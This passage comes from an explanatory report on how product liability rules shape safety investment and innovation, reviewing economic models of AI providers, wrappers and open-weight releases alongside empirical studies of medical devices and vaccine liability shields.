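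The wrapper also charges less for the more dangerous product, at $1.02, while the solvent firm has to charge $1.08 even after the safety training. Customers who do not bear the harm therefore have a reason to choose the wrapper. Making downstream firms liable could move business towards the firms least able to pay damages.

### The provider's share of the gain

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, by Nikita Tsoy, examines the relationship between a provider and its customers more closely. In the model, one provider serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The order of moves is:

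1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over its access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add itself.
4. The firms decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

Each firm's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the provider's safety investment and k is the firm's own, both measured in safety training examples. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data help less with a firm's particular task than the firm's own data do. The term a is the cost that would remain even with perfect safety training, b is the size of the avoidable accident costs, and β measures how quickly training reduces them. If β is one half, quadrupling effective training halves the avoidable costs.

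In the basic version, the downstream firms pay for all accidents. The provider still has some reason to invest in safety, because a safer model saves its customers money and the provider can bargain for part of that saving. But it pays the whole cost and collects only part of the gain. Suppose that safer training would save each of ten travel agencies $1 million and that the provider can bargain for half of this. It would receive $5 million for work worth $10 million, so it would turn down a safety project that cost $7 million. The agencies would all be better off if they paid for the project together, but each bargains with the provider separately.

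Tsoy finds that a provider invests more in safety when it charges subscriptions than when it adds a margin to the price of each token, the unit of text by which providers usually bill API customers. A margin on tokens raises the cost of every extra sale, so a firm that pays it also loses business to its rivals. The firm will therefore agree to pay the provider less, which leaves the provider with less to gain from making the model safer.

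Competition generally leads downstream firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with lower accident costs takes customers from the others. Downstream firms invest less when the provider invests more, but never by enough to reduce the combined level of safety.

Tsoy then makes the provider liable as well. Its liability has a part that safety training can reduce, b_p, and a part that it cannot, a_p. Combined safety investment rises or falls with a product of two terms:

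- without provider liability: (1 − a − w) × b
- with provider liability: (1 − a − a_p − w) × (b + b_p)

The 1 is the price at which no customer would buy, and w is the cost of running the model. Liability raises the second term by adding avoidable claims. It lowers the first term because the firms sell less and gain less from each improvement.

In an invented example, if a + w is 0.50 and b is 0.020, their product is 0.0100. If the new liability is mostly avoidable, with b_p = 0.010 and a_p = 0.010, the product rises to 0.0147 and investment goes up. If it is mostly unavoidable, with b_p = 0.001 and a_p = 0.050, the product falls to about 0.0095 and investment goes down. Making a provider pay for accidents that no training could have prevented can therefore reduce its spending on training that would prevent others.

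A liable provider also cares how careful its customers are. In this version of the model, the provider bargains with each customer over the customer's safety investment as well as the fee, so provider liability can lead to safety conditions for customers.

If the law only moves existing liability from the downstream firms to the provider, however, the provider raises its access fees to cover the cost, and safety investment and profits do not change, as in the first two rows of the table above. This result holds only if everyone can pay and the firms know how much the provider has invested before they agree on a fee. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic harm and considers only "lower-impact errors" that become rarer with more training data. The result therefore doesn't show that it is unimportant who is liable for a disaster too costly for any access fee to cover.

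### Accuracy that users cannot see

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) assumes that customers cannot observe what a developer spends on accuracy. In the model, a professional such as a doctor chooses between a safe option, like an established drug, and a risky one, like surgery. The risky option is worth V to her, but with probability q it does the patient harm H, which is larger than V. She gets advice from an AI system, which with probability ρ rests on sound information and is correct. Otherwise the system is hallucinating, and its advice is right only half the time. She can pay to check the advice, which reveals a hallucination with probability m.

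If the doctor is liable, she has the right incentive to check, because she bears the cost of both checking and the harm from a missed error. But the developer invests nothing in accuracy, because it does not pay for its errors and cannot charge more for an improvement that buyers cannot see.

If the developer is liable, greater accuracy reduces the damages it pays. It still invests less in accuracy than would be best for society, because it ignores the direct benefit to the doctor. The doctor also has less reason to check the answers, since the developer pays when she follows bad advice. In the dollar example, suppose a solvent doctor could check each answer for $0.04 and catch four-fifths of the harmful errors. The check saves her $0.08 in expected claims if she is liable, but if the provider is liable, it saves her no money and at most may protect her reputation.

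A doctor who worries about her reputation may use the AI less when the developer is liable. She expects that she will not bother to check its advice, and that her patients will blame her anyway if it is wrong.

Whether user or developer liability is better depends on how accurate the technology is before the developer improves it. If it is very inaccurate, nobody uses it for high-risk decisions. At intermediate levels, checking prevents a lot of harm, so user liability can be better. At high levels, checking adds little, and developer liability is better because it still encourages further improvement. De Chiara and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical case in which the risky option turns out badly 30 per cent of the time, the harm is five times the benefit, and a check catches 80 per cent of hallucinations. Their formulas imply that a liable user checks when initial accuracy is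 between about 14 and 89 per cent, and that developer liability becomes the better rule at about 65 per cent. These numbers do not come from data on real AI systems.

The switch is awkward for courts. AI systems can improve a great deal in the years before a claim reaches judgment, so a precedent that suited the technology at the time of the injury may be outdated by the ruling. Accuracy also varies between tasks, so the best rule for drug interactions might be wrong for rare cancers.

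Improvements can also have perverse effects in this model. Better checking by users can make the AI less accurate, because if users catch 80 per cent of hallucinations, each gain in accuracy saves a liable developer 80 per cent less than if they caught none. Greater accuracy can also lead users to stop checking while checking is still worthwhile. De Chiara and colleagues considered a compromise in which the developer is liable if the user has checked the AI's advice, and the user is liable otherwise. Users may then check only to shift liability, and courts must establish whether they really checked. Once the AI is accurate enough that users stop checking, the developer escapes liability and stops investing in accuracy.

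The conflict between the two rules disappears in two situations. One is when the risk is low enough that the professional would take the risky option even without advice. She then follows the AI's go-ahead without checking it, whoever is liable, so developer liability is always better. The other is when the AI's accuracy is public. User liability then achieves the best outcome for both checking and investment, because the developer can charge for improvements. Trustworthy published error rates could therefore partly replace developer liability, as could a voluntary indemnity, which gives the developer a reason to prevent the losses it has promised to cover. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's offer to protect customers sued over its AI's copyright infringements might work this way.

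### Customers who cannot pay

De Chiara and colleagues assume that both the developer and the user can pay for any harm. Hay and Spier's *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (2005) examines what happens when users of products such as guns cannot pay for the injuries they cause to other people. When buyers can pay and can see how safe a product is, the best strict liability rule holds only the buyers liable. They then use the product carefully, pay extra for worthwhile safety features, and buy the right amount. Buyers who cannot pay for the harm prefer a cheap and dangerous product, and manufacturers in a competitive market supply it.

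Hay and Spier propose that the user pay as much as possible and the manufacturer pay the rest. In the dollar example, the wrapper would pay $0.02 per request and the provider $0.08. The access fee would rise to $0.48 and the customer's price to $1.10. Halving the injuries would now save the two firms $0.05 together, so the $0.03 of safety training would be worth buying.

The wrapper would still take too little care. Suppose it could prevent a fifth of the injuries by spending $0.015 per request on testing. This would avoid $0.02 of harm but save the wrapper only $0.004, so it would not test unless the provider insisted.

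This rule can also backfire when some users are much more dangerous than others. Hay and Spier describe a product that costs $10 to make. 99 per cent of buyers cause no harm and value it at $12.99, while 1 per cent cause $300 of harm each and value it at $310.01. None of the buyers can pay for the harm they cause. If the manufacturer is not liable, it charges $10 and everyone buys. If it is liable, it has to charge at least $13 to cover the average harm, which is a cent more than the harmless buyers will pay. They stop buying, and the price rises to $310. The dangerous buyers still buy the product and cause the same harm, while almost all of its value to society is lost.

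An AI provider that charged every customer for the average harm could drive away careful firms with thin margins. Solvent customers would also pay twice, once through the fee and again when someone sued them. Hay and Spier find that sellers respond by offering solvent buyers a separate product without the liability charge. Sellers make that product safer than is worth the extra production cost, so that insolvent buyers will not want it.

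These problems arise because a manufacturer cannot tell its customers apart or control what they do after the sale. An API provider can do both to some extent, since every request passes through its computers. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models a platform that can raise the price it charges firms, or spend money to detect and block the harmful ones. Platform liability is unnecessary if those firms can pay for the harm they cause, but if they cannot, it gives the platform a reason to screen them. The best amount of platform liability may still be less than all the harm the firms cannot pay for, because the platform ignores some of the benefit to the firms and could spend too much on screening.

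Screening matters to this argument. Zennyo (2023) found in *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* that platform liability can reduce sellers' investment in safety, and that it is less likely to benefit consumers when sellers cannot pay. The benefits increase if the platform invests in screening sellers. Both models concern online marketplaces and similar platforms, so applying them to AI providers is an inference. The inference is more plausible for a provider that monitors how customers use its model than for one that only counts their tokens.

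Extending liability up the chain also raises the question of where to stop. Timothy McVeigh made the Oklahoma City bomb from fertiliser and diesel fuel and loaded it into a rented truck. Hay and Spier ask whether the suppliers of all three should have been liable. An AI supply chain could include the company that rented out the chips.

In these models, a lab might leave a risky product to wrappers if courts hold only the seller of the final product liable. A poorly funded wrapper then avoids $0.08 of the cost of each request. The lab can take some of that saving through a higher access fee, but it gives up the profit on the final product. If courts make the lab pay whatever the wrapper cannot, this advantage disappears. The lab then bears most of the harm from products it did not design, which gives it a reason to sell the product itself or to supply only solvent customers.

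Leaving products to specialised downstream firms may also improve safety. In Tsoy's model, a firm's own data improve safety on its task more than the provider's general data do. A company that sells only medical software might therefore prevent errors more cheaply than a general AI lab, but liability encourages it to do so only if it has enough money or insurance to pay damages.

### Models without an access fee

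None of these models includes a lab that decides whether to publish its weights, so any conclusions they support about open weights are inferences. A developer that releases weights for free has no access fee through which to recover the cost of liability. If it had to pay $0.10 for each request that other people ran on their own computers, a billion requests would cost it $100 million and bring in no revenue. An API provider with the same liability could pass most of the cost on to its customers. Equal liability would therefore favour API access, especially for popular models.

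Liability would favour open weights if the law made API providers pay and exempted free releases. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that the EU's new product liability directive has such an exemption, for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. American product liability law has a similar gap, though negligence law does not. Even so, a lab that profits from access fees has little reason to give them up to avoid a liability cost that its customers mostly pay. The exemption is more likely to matter for a model that would have earned little anyway.

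Releasing a model for free removes one reason to invest in safety. In Tsoy's analysis, a provider invests partly because it can charge more for a safer model, an incentive that a developer charging nothing lacks. Solvent companies that use the weights would still do their own safety training if they were liable, but each would repeat work that a provider could have done once for all of them. Tsoy finds that combined safety investment is generally lower when firms use an open-weight model than when they buy access. That comparison assumes that the open model comes with no additional safety training, although some developers do provide it. If firms merely have the option of using open weights, the provider has to lower its fees, but its safety investment does not change.

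The developer also loses control of the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that users can copy, modify and redistribute downloaded weights without the developer's knowledge, so a release is irreversible. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that developers cannot monitor how people use the weights or trace misuse to its source, and that malicious users can remove the safety features. A liable developer therefore can't block harmful customers the way Hua and Spier's platform does, or make users install a fix. It can only make the model safer before release, leave out dangerous capabilities, or keep the weights private.

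Tampering makes safety training less worthwhile. In the dollar example, training that halved the injuries saved $0.05 per request and cost $0.03. If the people who account for half of that saving removed the safeguards, the training would save only $0.025, less than it costs, and a liable developer would not pay for it. Strict enough liability could then lead the developer to cancel the release without first trying to make the model safer.

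Companies that host open-weight models for paying customers charge fees and can monitor use, so the arguments for making an API provider liable largely apply to them too. The EU directive covers open-weight models that firms distribute commercially or build into products that earn revenue. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that holding these firms liable would increase investment in safety. Such liability would have little effect on people who run the weights on their own computers, whom victims may never be able to identify.

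## Statistical studies of manufacturers and medical devices

In the economic models, liability can increase or reduce research, depending on how risky the new technology is, who pays for the harm and what buyers can see. Only data can show which effect is larger in practice. Four large statistical studies of American manufacturers address the question, but none covers AI. Three of them cover only medical devices and are by the same two economists, Galasso and Luo, so they are not independent checks on one another.

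### Insurance costs and research spending

The economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore published the first large study in 1993. They compared the expected product-liability insurance costs of large manufacturers in several industries between 1980 and 1984 with each firm's research intensity (research spending relative to sales). According to Galasso and Luo's summary, research intensity rose with liability costs when those costs were low or moderate, and fell only when they were very high. At the average liability cost in the sample, liability increased research intensity by 15 per cent. The link was mainly with research on products rather than manufacturing processes. This makes sense if firms were redesigning products to avoid claims, since making production cheaper does not make a dangerous design safer.

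The study's main weakness is that it compares different firms rather than following the same firms through a change in the law. An inventive firm may pay more for insurance because it sells unfamiliar products. Viscusi (2012), in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, reports that industries with rapid technological change or many patents had high liability costs relative to sales, while those without new products had lower costs for bodily injury. He takes this as a sign that courts dislike novel technology. If he is right, some of the correlation exists because research raises liability costs, but he accepts that causality is difficult to sort out.

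Insurance premiums are also an imperfect measure of liability. Many large firms insure themselves, so premiums understate their liability costs. Premiums jumped in the mid-1980s even though products did not appear to have become more dangerous.

Viscusi is more critical of liability than Galasso and Luo are. He stresses that very high costs lead firms to withdraw products or give up on new ones, and he doubts that customers would always want to pay for the extra safety that moderate liability produces. The 1993 data cannot settle this disagreement because they record how much firms spent on research, not what the research was for.

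### Caps on damages against doctors

A change in the law gives better evidence than a comparison of firms at one point in time, especially if the change affects some places and not others. After the insurance crisis of the mid-1980s, many states limited what injured people could recover. Viscusi counts 12 states that enacted liability reforms in 1985, 22 in 1986 and 12 in 1987. Researchers can compare how outcomes changed in a state that passed a reform with how they changed over the same years in states that did not, a method called difference-in-differences.

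*Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016) examines how medical device patenting changed when states capped non-economic damages, such as compensation for pain and suffering, which often make up a large part of an award. It counts device patents from 1985 to 2005 by the inventor's home state. Patenting was roughly 14 per cent lower when a state had a cap, and most of the fall came more than five years after the reform. The version published in 2017 gives the figure as 15 per cent.

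The fall fits Galasso and Luo's model, in which protecting doctors can reduce their demand for devices that help them avoid accidents, such as a tool for delivering a baby whose head is wedged in the pelvis during a caesarean. Doctors have reason to want such tools because the average doctor spends 50.7 months, or about 11 per cent of a forty-year career, with an unresolved claim, according to research on 40,916 doctors that Galasso and Luo cite. They also cite a finding that caps reduce the number of malpractice cases per 1,000 doctors by 10 to 15 per cent.

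The pattern across specialties supports this explanation. Patenting fell much more in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics, than in dentistry and optics, where the effect was small and statistically insignificant. Caps also had no effect on patents for non-medical measuring and testing instruments, so a general decline in invention in those states is unlikely to be the cause. The explanation remains an inference, however, because the data cover patents rather than what doctors bought.

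Most of the decline was among inventors in the states that passed the caps. This is surprising because companies sell devices across the country, so a cap in one state could affect inventors in another. Galasso and Luo attribute a sizeable part of it to practising doctors, who invent many devices themselves and respond to the law where they work.

A 15 per cent fall in patents probably overstates the loss to patients, because the fall was concentrated among inventions of middling value, as measured by how often later patents cited them. The most and least valuable inventions did not decline significantly. Fewer safety patents also would not prove that caps made people less safe overall. Viscusi cites a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, who estimated that liability reforms, including caps, prevented about 24,000 accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000, not counting motor vehicle accidents.

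### Five cents' worth of polymer

In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw joint implants. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved its product in 1983, and surgeons quickly adopted it. Several years later, they began to find that the implants were breaking into fragments and that patients were losing bone. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, facing many lawsuits.

Patients then sued DuPont, the large chemical company that had supplied the polymer, filing 651 lawsuits on behalf of 1,605 patients and spouses. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of the polymer, and DuPont's total revenue from the implants was a few thousand dollars. Over the same period, patients with silicone breast implants sued the companies that had supplied the silicone.

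Suppliers had long relied on court-made rules under which a company that sells a sound raw material is not liable for what a customer makes of it. DuPont's victories suggest that those rules worked in the end, but the company still faced ten years of legal costs. In January 1993 it told its customers that it would stop selling materials for permanent implants within about a year, according to a letter reproduced in Galasso and Luo's *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* Makers of temporary implants could keep buying only under a contract that set out how DuPont's risk would be managed. Other large suppliers also left. In an industry survey, about 60 per cent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly for fear of lawsuits. Many of those that stayed required customers to indemnify them against legal losses and prove that they could afford to do so. Some chipmakers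 also refused to sell circuits for implanted devices, according to an executive at the device maker Medtronic.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, a draft of their 2022 article, measured what happened to research on implants other than jaw and breast implants. They divided American medical device patents from 1985 to 1995 into about 2,700 narrow technical classes and compared the classes made up mostly of implants with the rest. They excluded jaw and breast implants because those products had failed and drawn lawsuits, so research on them would have declined anyway.

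Before 1990, implant classes averaged 0.52 fewer patents a year than other device classes. From 1990, the other classes averaged 2.06 patents a year, so implant classes would have averaged 1.54 if the gap had stayed the same. Their actual average was 0.56 lower, a shortfall of 36 per cent. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990, and the gap then widened year by year as more suppliers withdrew.

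The estimate of 36 per cent depends on an assumption about growth. The implant classes started with fewer patents, so they would have added fewer than the other group even if both had grown at the same percentage rate. Two models in Galasso and Luo's appendix that use percentage changes imply declines of about 14 and 27 per cent, and the smaller one is only weakly significant. The finding that implant patenting fell is therefore better supported than the size of the fall.

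The shortage of supplies appears to have been an important cause of the decline in implant patenting. Galasso and Luo found no drop in surgical procedures involving implants compared with other procedures, which suggests that patients had not lost confidence in implants. Foreign implant makers also reduced their patenting much less than American ones. They faced the same American customers and courts but had easier access to foreign materials, so the difference is more likely to reflect the shortage than a greater fear of being sued.

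The liability risk facing suppliers reduced research on implants but not on polymers, even at DuPont. Medical implants brought in a tiny share of suppliers' revenue, so leaving that market barely changed the value of their polymer research. Little of the lost implant research moved to other devices. The result changed little when the economists removed companies that patented in both areas, and they estimated that such shifts accounted for no more than 17 per cent of the total effect.

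Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices could have been worth at least $4.1 billion a year to patients, hospitals and manufacturers. This figure does not fully count the harm some of those devices might have done, so it is not an estimate of society's loss.

### The law that brought the suppliers back

Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. It protects companies that supply raw materials and components for implants if they do not take part in designing, testing or producing the implant and what they supply is not itself dangerous or defective. A supplier that meets these conditions can ask a court to dismiss it from a case early. Injured patients can still sue the implant's manufacturer, which chose the material and designed the product.

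Letting suppliers out of lawsuits early may matter more than changing who is liable, since DuPont had already been winning its cases under the old rules. Suppliers invoked the Act in five cases in its first 18 years and won all of them.

Patenting of implants by American firms began to recover around 2000 and returned to its earlier level relative to other devices by about 2002. The timing fits the Act, but device makers had also found substitute materials and offered suppliers stronger indemnities, so the law may not explain the whole recovery. Patenting did not rise above its old relative level to make up for the lost years, and Galasso and Luo conclude that much of the research was lost, not just postponed.

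### When the manufacturer is in court

In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), Galasso and Luo studied lawsuits against medical device makers, rather than against suppliers of materials such as DuPont. They followed 45 leading firms from 1995 to 2020 across 2,089 narrow product categories, such as a particular type of hip joint. Their data on lawsuits came from multidistrict litigation, a procedure in which federal courts bring many similar cases before one judge. Plaintiffs had filed more than 215,000 such cases against 16 of the firms, but the cases involved only 28 product categories.

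In years without litigation, a firm in one of the affected categories had a 37 per cent chance of asking the FDA to approve or clear at least one new product. During litigation, that chance fell by about 15 percentage points, or 40 per cent. Other firms in the same category also introduced fewer products, though the drop was about half as large. The median litigation lasted about seven years.

The slowdown did not spread to other categories, even closely related ones. A company facing claims over one type of hip implant did not introduce fewer hip implants of other types, and defendants introduced slightly more products elsewhere in the same medical specialty. From about the second year after the litigation ended, companies introduced new products in the affected category at their earlier rate.

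Firms patented slightly more in the relevant fields during these years, and a larger share of their patents concerned safety, as judged by words such as "safe", "error" or "failure" in the title or summary. They seem to have continued their research but delayed selling the results. Product introductions stayed low until each litigation ended, however long it lasted, which fits the lawyers' worry that a redesign could help the plaintiffs. If firms had only needed time to develop a safer product, introductions should have recovered during the longer cases.

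Devices introduced during litigation also had fewer reported injuries and deaths than earlier ones, and those introduced afterwards had fewer still. A smaller share of the reports involved serious harm. But the economists did not know how many patients used each device. Injuries could have fallen because doctors used the devices less, and the share of serious ones could have fallen because doctors avoided using the devices on the sickest patients. The safety patents don't depend on how often doctors use a device, but they show only what firms were working on, not whether that work protected anyone.

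Other causes could explain part of the 40 per cent. Bad publicity, for instance, might attract lawsuits and make a new version harder to sell. When Galasso and Luo allowed for separate trends in each firm's narrowest technology groups, which had about two categories each, the estimate fell by half and was only weakly significant. They therefore looked for events that changed the risk of a lawsuit for reasons unrelated to a firm's new product plans.

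### A hidden database and a Supreme Court ruling

The FDA collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving devices, and normally puts them in a public database, which plaintiffs' lawyers search for possible cases. But from 1999 to 2019, the agency let some manufacturers send summary reports to a separate, unpublished system. In those years that system received 5.8 million reports and the public database received 8.2 million. Few people knew about the unpublished system until Kaiser Health News reported on it in March 2019. A former head of the FDA said he hadn't known about it either.

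Lawsuits became more likely as the number of public reports rose, but hidden reports made no difference. Two devices with the same number of reported problems could therefore face different risks of a lawsuit because lawyers could see the problems of only one. Galasso and Luo used this difference to estimate the effect of litigation and again found that it reduced new products. Since a firm's decision to use the hidden system might be related to its plans, they repeated the estimate using whether the firm was likely to have known that the system existed, and also found a reduction.

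Their other source of variation was *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a 2008 Supreme Court decision about preemption, the principle that federal law can override state law. The riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must submit scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective. The Court ruled that patients could not use state law to challenge aspects of a device, typically its design, that the FDA had reviewed in this way. The ruling did not protect devices cleared through an easier route, which only requires the manufacturer to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Most moderately risky devices take this route.

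After the ruling, litigation over devices with premarket approval fell by about 3 percentage points relative to high-risk devices that had reached the market by the easier route. The remaining lawsuits no longer had a measurable effect on new products. Galasso and Luo suggest that these cases were more often about manufacturing defects, which give a firm less reason to hold back a new design.

Both natural experiments support the claim that litigation reduces new products, but neither gives a believable estimate of how much. They imply that a lawsuit lowers the chance of a new product by 109 to 353 percentage points, but a probability can't fall by more than 100. One likely reason is that the *Riegel* ruling lowered the expected cost of lawsuits for every approved device, including those nobody would have sued over. Multiplying the 3-point fall in litigation by the estimated effect of a lawsuit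 implies that the ruling raised the yearly chance of a new product by about 4 percentage points. The estimated effect attributes all of that rise to the few lawsuits the ruling prevented, although some of it probably came from firms that felt safer from lawsuits.

### Expected lawsuits and actual ones

These studies measure different kinds of liability, which explains part of their apparent disagreement.

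| Study | Liability measured | Who faced it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance costs, 1980–84 | Expected | Manufacturers | More research at low and moderate costs, less at very high ones |
| Damage caps, 1985–2005 | Expected | Doctors | About 15 per cent fewer device patents when liability was reduced |
| Implant suppliers, 1985–95 | Actual for DuPont, expected for many others | Suppliers | 36 per cent fewer implant patents (14 to 27 per cent in other models) |
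| Device lawsuits, 1995–2020 | Actual | Manufacturers | About 40 per cent fewer new-product applications during litigation |

A firm that expects lawsuits can avoid some of them by making a safer product, but once it is sued over units it has already sold, a new design cannot prevent those claims. Galasso and Luo therefore think liability can encourage research in advance even if lawsuits delay products later. They conclude that the American system does not substantially reduce investment in innovation.

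That conclusion is reasonable for established device makers but too simple as a general rule. Many of the suppliers that abandoned implant makers after 1990 had not been sued, but they expected lawsuits that could cost far more than their revenue from implants. This fits the 1993 finding that very high liability costs reduce research. The rise in new products after *Riegel* also suggests that lower expected liability can bring more devices to market, though not necessarily safer ones. Expected liability relative to what the firm earns from the product seems to matter most.

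There is less evidence on the direction of research than on its amount. The 1993 study distinguishes only between products and manufacturing processes. The damage caps study shows that patenting fell most where lawsuits were most common, and the device lawsuits study shows a temporary shift towards safety patents, as the Galasso–Luo model would predict. Galasso and Luo's 2021 study of CT scanners found a similar shift across a whole industry. After the media reported that patients had accidentally received too much radiation, manufacturers innovated more, especially in features that reduce radiation risk. Publicity set off that response, so the study cannot show what liability alone would have done.

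### What carries over to AI

The implant case is the closest match to the AI supply chain. Galasso and Luo expect suppliers to withdraw when three conditions hold: a large company sells the same input to many industries, many of its customers are small enough to go bankrupt, and the harm is too uncertain for the parties to divide the risk by contract. They name AI and robotics, where start-ups can be important, as natural settings for this problem. A model provider that sells API access to a thinly funded medical start-up could be in DuPont's position and might respond by forbidding all medical uses.

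A model provider might react less strongly than DuPont, though, because it earns access fees and can monitor what its customers do. DuPont earned almost nothing from implants and had no control over the polymer inside a patient's jaw. But a provider's control also weakens its claim to protection from liability. Under a law like the 1998 Act, a provider that helped to design or test the medical product would lose that protection, so it might give its customers less help with safety.

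The damage caps study suggests that doctors' liability could also influence AI products. If doctors remain responsible for the mistakes they make with an AI system's help, they have a reason to pay for tools that catch its errors. Developers could then find safety research profitable even if nobody can sue them. This has a precedent in medical devices, but for AI it is still a prediction, and it depends on doctors being able to tell which tools work.

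The effects of a lawsuit may not stay as narrow for AI as they did for devices. A hip implant and a pacemaker are separate products, often from separate divisions of a company, so a firm can hold back one without changing the other. But the same general AI model may answer questions about drugs, write code and act as a companion. If a lab changes that model in response to a lawsuit over medical advice, its other uses may change too. A lab could keep the effect narrow by only adding a filter for medical questions.

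Patents are a poor measure of what AI labs choose to build, because a lab can add a capability, refuse a category of requests or cancel a release without filing one. Patents were misleading even for devices, since patenting rose slightly during litigation while new products fell by 40 per cent. Records of launches, withdrawn features and changes to usage rules would be more informative for AI, although they would leave out projects that a lab dropped before announcing them.

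Product cycles also differ. A device maker can keep selling an existing implant while it waits seven years for litigation to end. An AI lab that froze its model for seven years would lose its customers to competitors, so such long delays are unlikely. The lab might instead release new models but hold back particular features, or make changes without describing them as safety fixes. The finding that firms delay products during litigation is therefore a weaker guide to AI than the finding that they shift their research towards safety.

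In the United States, a regulator reviews many medical devices before sale, but no regulator does this for general AI models. FDA review gave researchers a dated list of new products, and after 2008 it protected some manufacturers from lawsuits over their designs. An AI lab cannot get that protection for a general model, because there is no federal approval to which a court could defer. Lawsuits against a lab are also likely to be about design, because manufacturing-defect claims fit AI poorly. The device lawsuits that still affected new products were probably about manufacturing defects. Galasso and Luo expect suppliers' withdrawal to be a greater danger where regulation is light or the technology is new, and both conditions apply to general AI models.

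## Liability shields for vaccines, drugs and small aircraft

The 1998 law that helped bring suppliers back to the implant market still let patients sue the implant's manufacturer. Congress had already gone further for childhood vaccines in 1986, when it protected the manufacturers themselves. In 1994 it freed the makers of small aircraft from most claims over old planes. Economists have studied how firms and their customers responded when most of the liability was removed.

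The vaccine law followed a surge of lawsuits in the early 1980s, especially over DTP, a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). Families alleged that it caused severe neurological injuries. *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?* (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023) reports that suits against three DTP manufacturers rose from 4 in 1980 to 73 in 1984, while the average claim rose from $10.8 million to $46.5 million. By 1986, only two companies still made DTP for the American market, and the measles-mumps-rubella and polio vaccines each had one manufacturer.

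The lawsuits also raised prices. DTP differs from the diphtheria-tetanus vaccine (DT) only in its pertussis component, which costs very little to make. In 1975 a dose of DTP cost 76 cents and a dose of DT cost 74 cents. *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2010) compares the two vaccines and finds that liability accounted for nearly 96 per cent of the price of DTP by 1986. The paper builds on earlier work by the economist Richard Manning.

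Companies also left because of regulatory costs and poor returns, according to Reason's *We Lost the Lyme Vaccine*, an opinion article that defends the shield. It reports that the number of vaccine manufacturers fell from 26 in 1967 to 17 in 1980, before the worst of the litigation. The shield may have slowed the exits, but by 1996, eight years after it took effect, only eight companies made vaccines licensed in the United States.

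### How the vaccine programme works

Under the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, a person injured by a covered vaccine must first file a claim with a federal compensation programme, which began work in 1988. Specialist judicial officers called special masters decide the claims. A table lists the injuries linked to each vaccine and how soon after vaccination they must appear. If an injury fits the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless there is evidence of another cause. For other injuries, the claimant must prove causation. The programme is no-fault, so claimants do not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. It pays at most $250,000 for a death or for pain and suffering, and it covers reasonable legal fees even for many claims that fail.

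A claimant who rejects the outcome can still sue the manufacturer, but on narrower grounds. The Act, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine's *Priorities for the National Vaccine Plan* (2010), rules out liability for unavoidable side effects if the vaccine was properly prepared and carried proper warnings. If the manufacturer followed the FDA's rules, courts presume that its warnings were adequate and do not award punitive damages. It loses both protections if it wrongfully withheld safety information from the regulator. The Supreme Court strengthened the shield in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) by protecting manufacturers from design-defect claims.

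A tax on each dose pays for the programme. At first the government set the tax to match expected injury costs, from 6 cents for DT to $4.56 for DTP, so riskier types of vaccine still cost more to sell. But a company that made its own version safer saved nothing unless Congress lowered the tax on it, so the tax was a weaker incentive than liability. Since about 1998 the tax has been a flat 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents, regardless of the vaccine's risk.

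By January 2026 the programme had decided 25,652 claims, compensated 12,588 and paid out about $5.5 billion, according to the American Action Forum's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*. For vaccines distributed between 2006 and 2023, it compensated about one person for every million doses. About 60 per cent of compensation comes from settlements in which the government did not conclude that the vaccine caused the injury, so the awards are not a count of proven vaccine injuries.

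### Production and clinical trials

Kim and colleagues collected data on 25 types of vaccine from 1980 to 1995, including doses distributed, prices and clinical trials. They used difference-in-differences to compare four types that the 1986 Act shielded (DT for children, DTP, MMR and oral polio) with eleven others. They also studied two expansions of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. In 1984 Medicare began to cover co-payments for hepatitis B vaccination for people at risk, and in 1993 it began to cover flu vaccination in full.

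The shield increased production by about 3.7 million doses a year for each protected vaccine, mostly from the third year on. The Medicare expansions increased it by about 20 million. Kim and colleagues conclude that subsidising demand can have three to six times the effect of a shield, and suggest that it could be more cost-effective.

That ratio depends heavily on flu vaccine, which people take every year. When the economists analysed the subsidies separately, flu production rose by about 32 million doses, but hepatitis B production rose by only about 3 million, slightly less than the effect of the shield. The ratio also ignores cost. Medicare spent nearly $1.4 billion on flu, pneumococcal and hepatitis B vaccines in 2019, and the study does not compare extra doses per dollar.

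The subsidies produced about 3.2 extra clinical trials a year for each vaccine type. The estimate for the shield was about 1.4, but it was not statistically significant. When Kim and colleagues divided the data by market structure, they found a significant increase of 0.8 trials for vaccines with a single manufacturer and no significant effect where several firms competed. Their explanation is that a monopolist keeps most of what it saves on liability as profit, while competing firms have to pass the savings on to customers.

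The explanation is plausible, but the data do not show that competing firms failed to respond. The estimated effect in competitive markets was about 2 extra trials a year, which was larger than the estimate for monopolies. But it came from only 80 observations and was so imprecise that the true effect could have been a decrease or a much larger increase.

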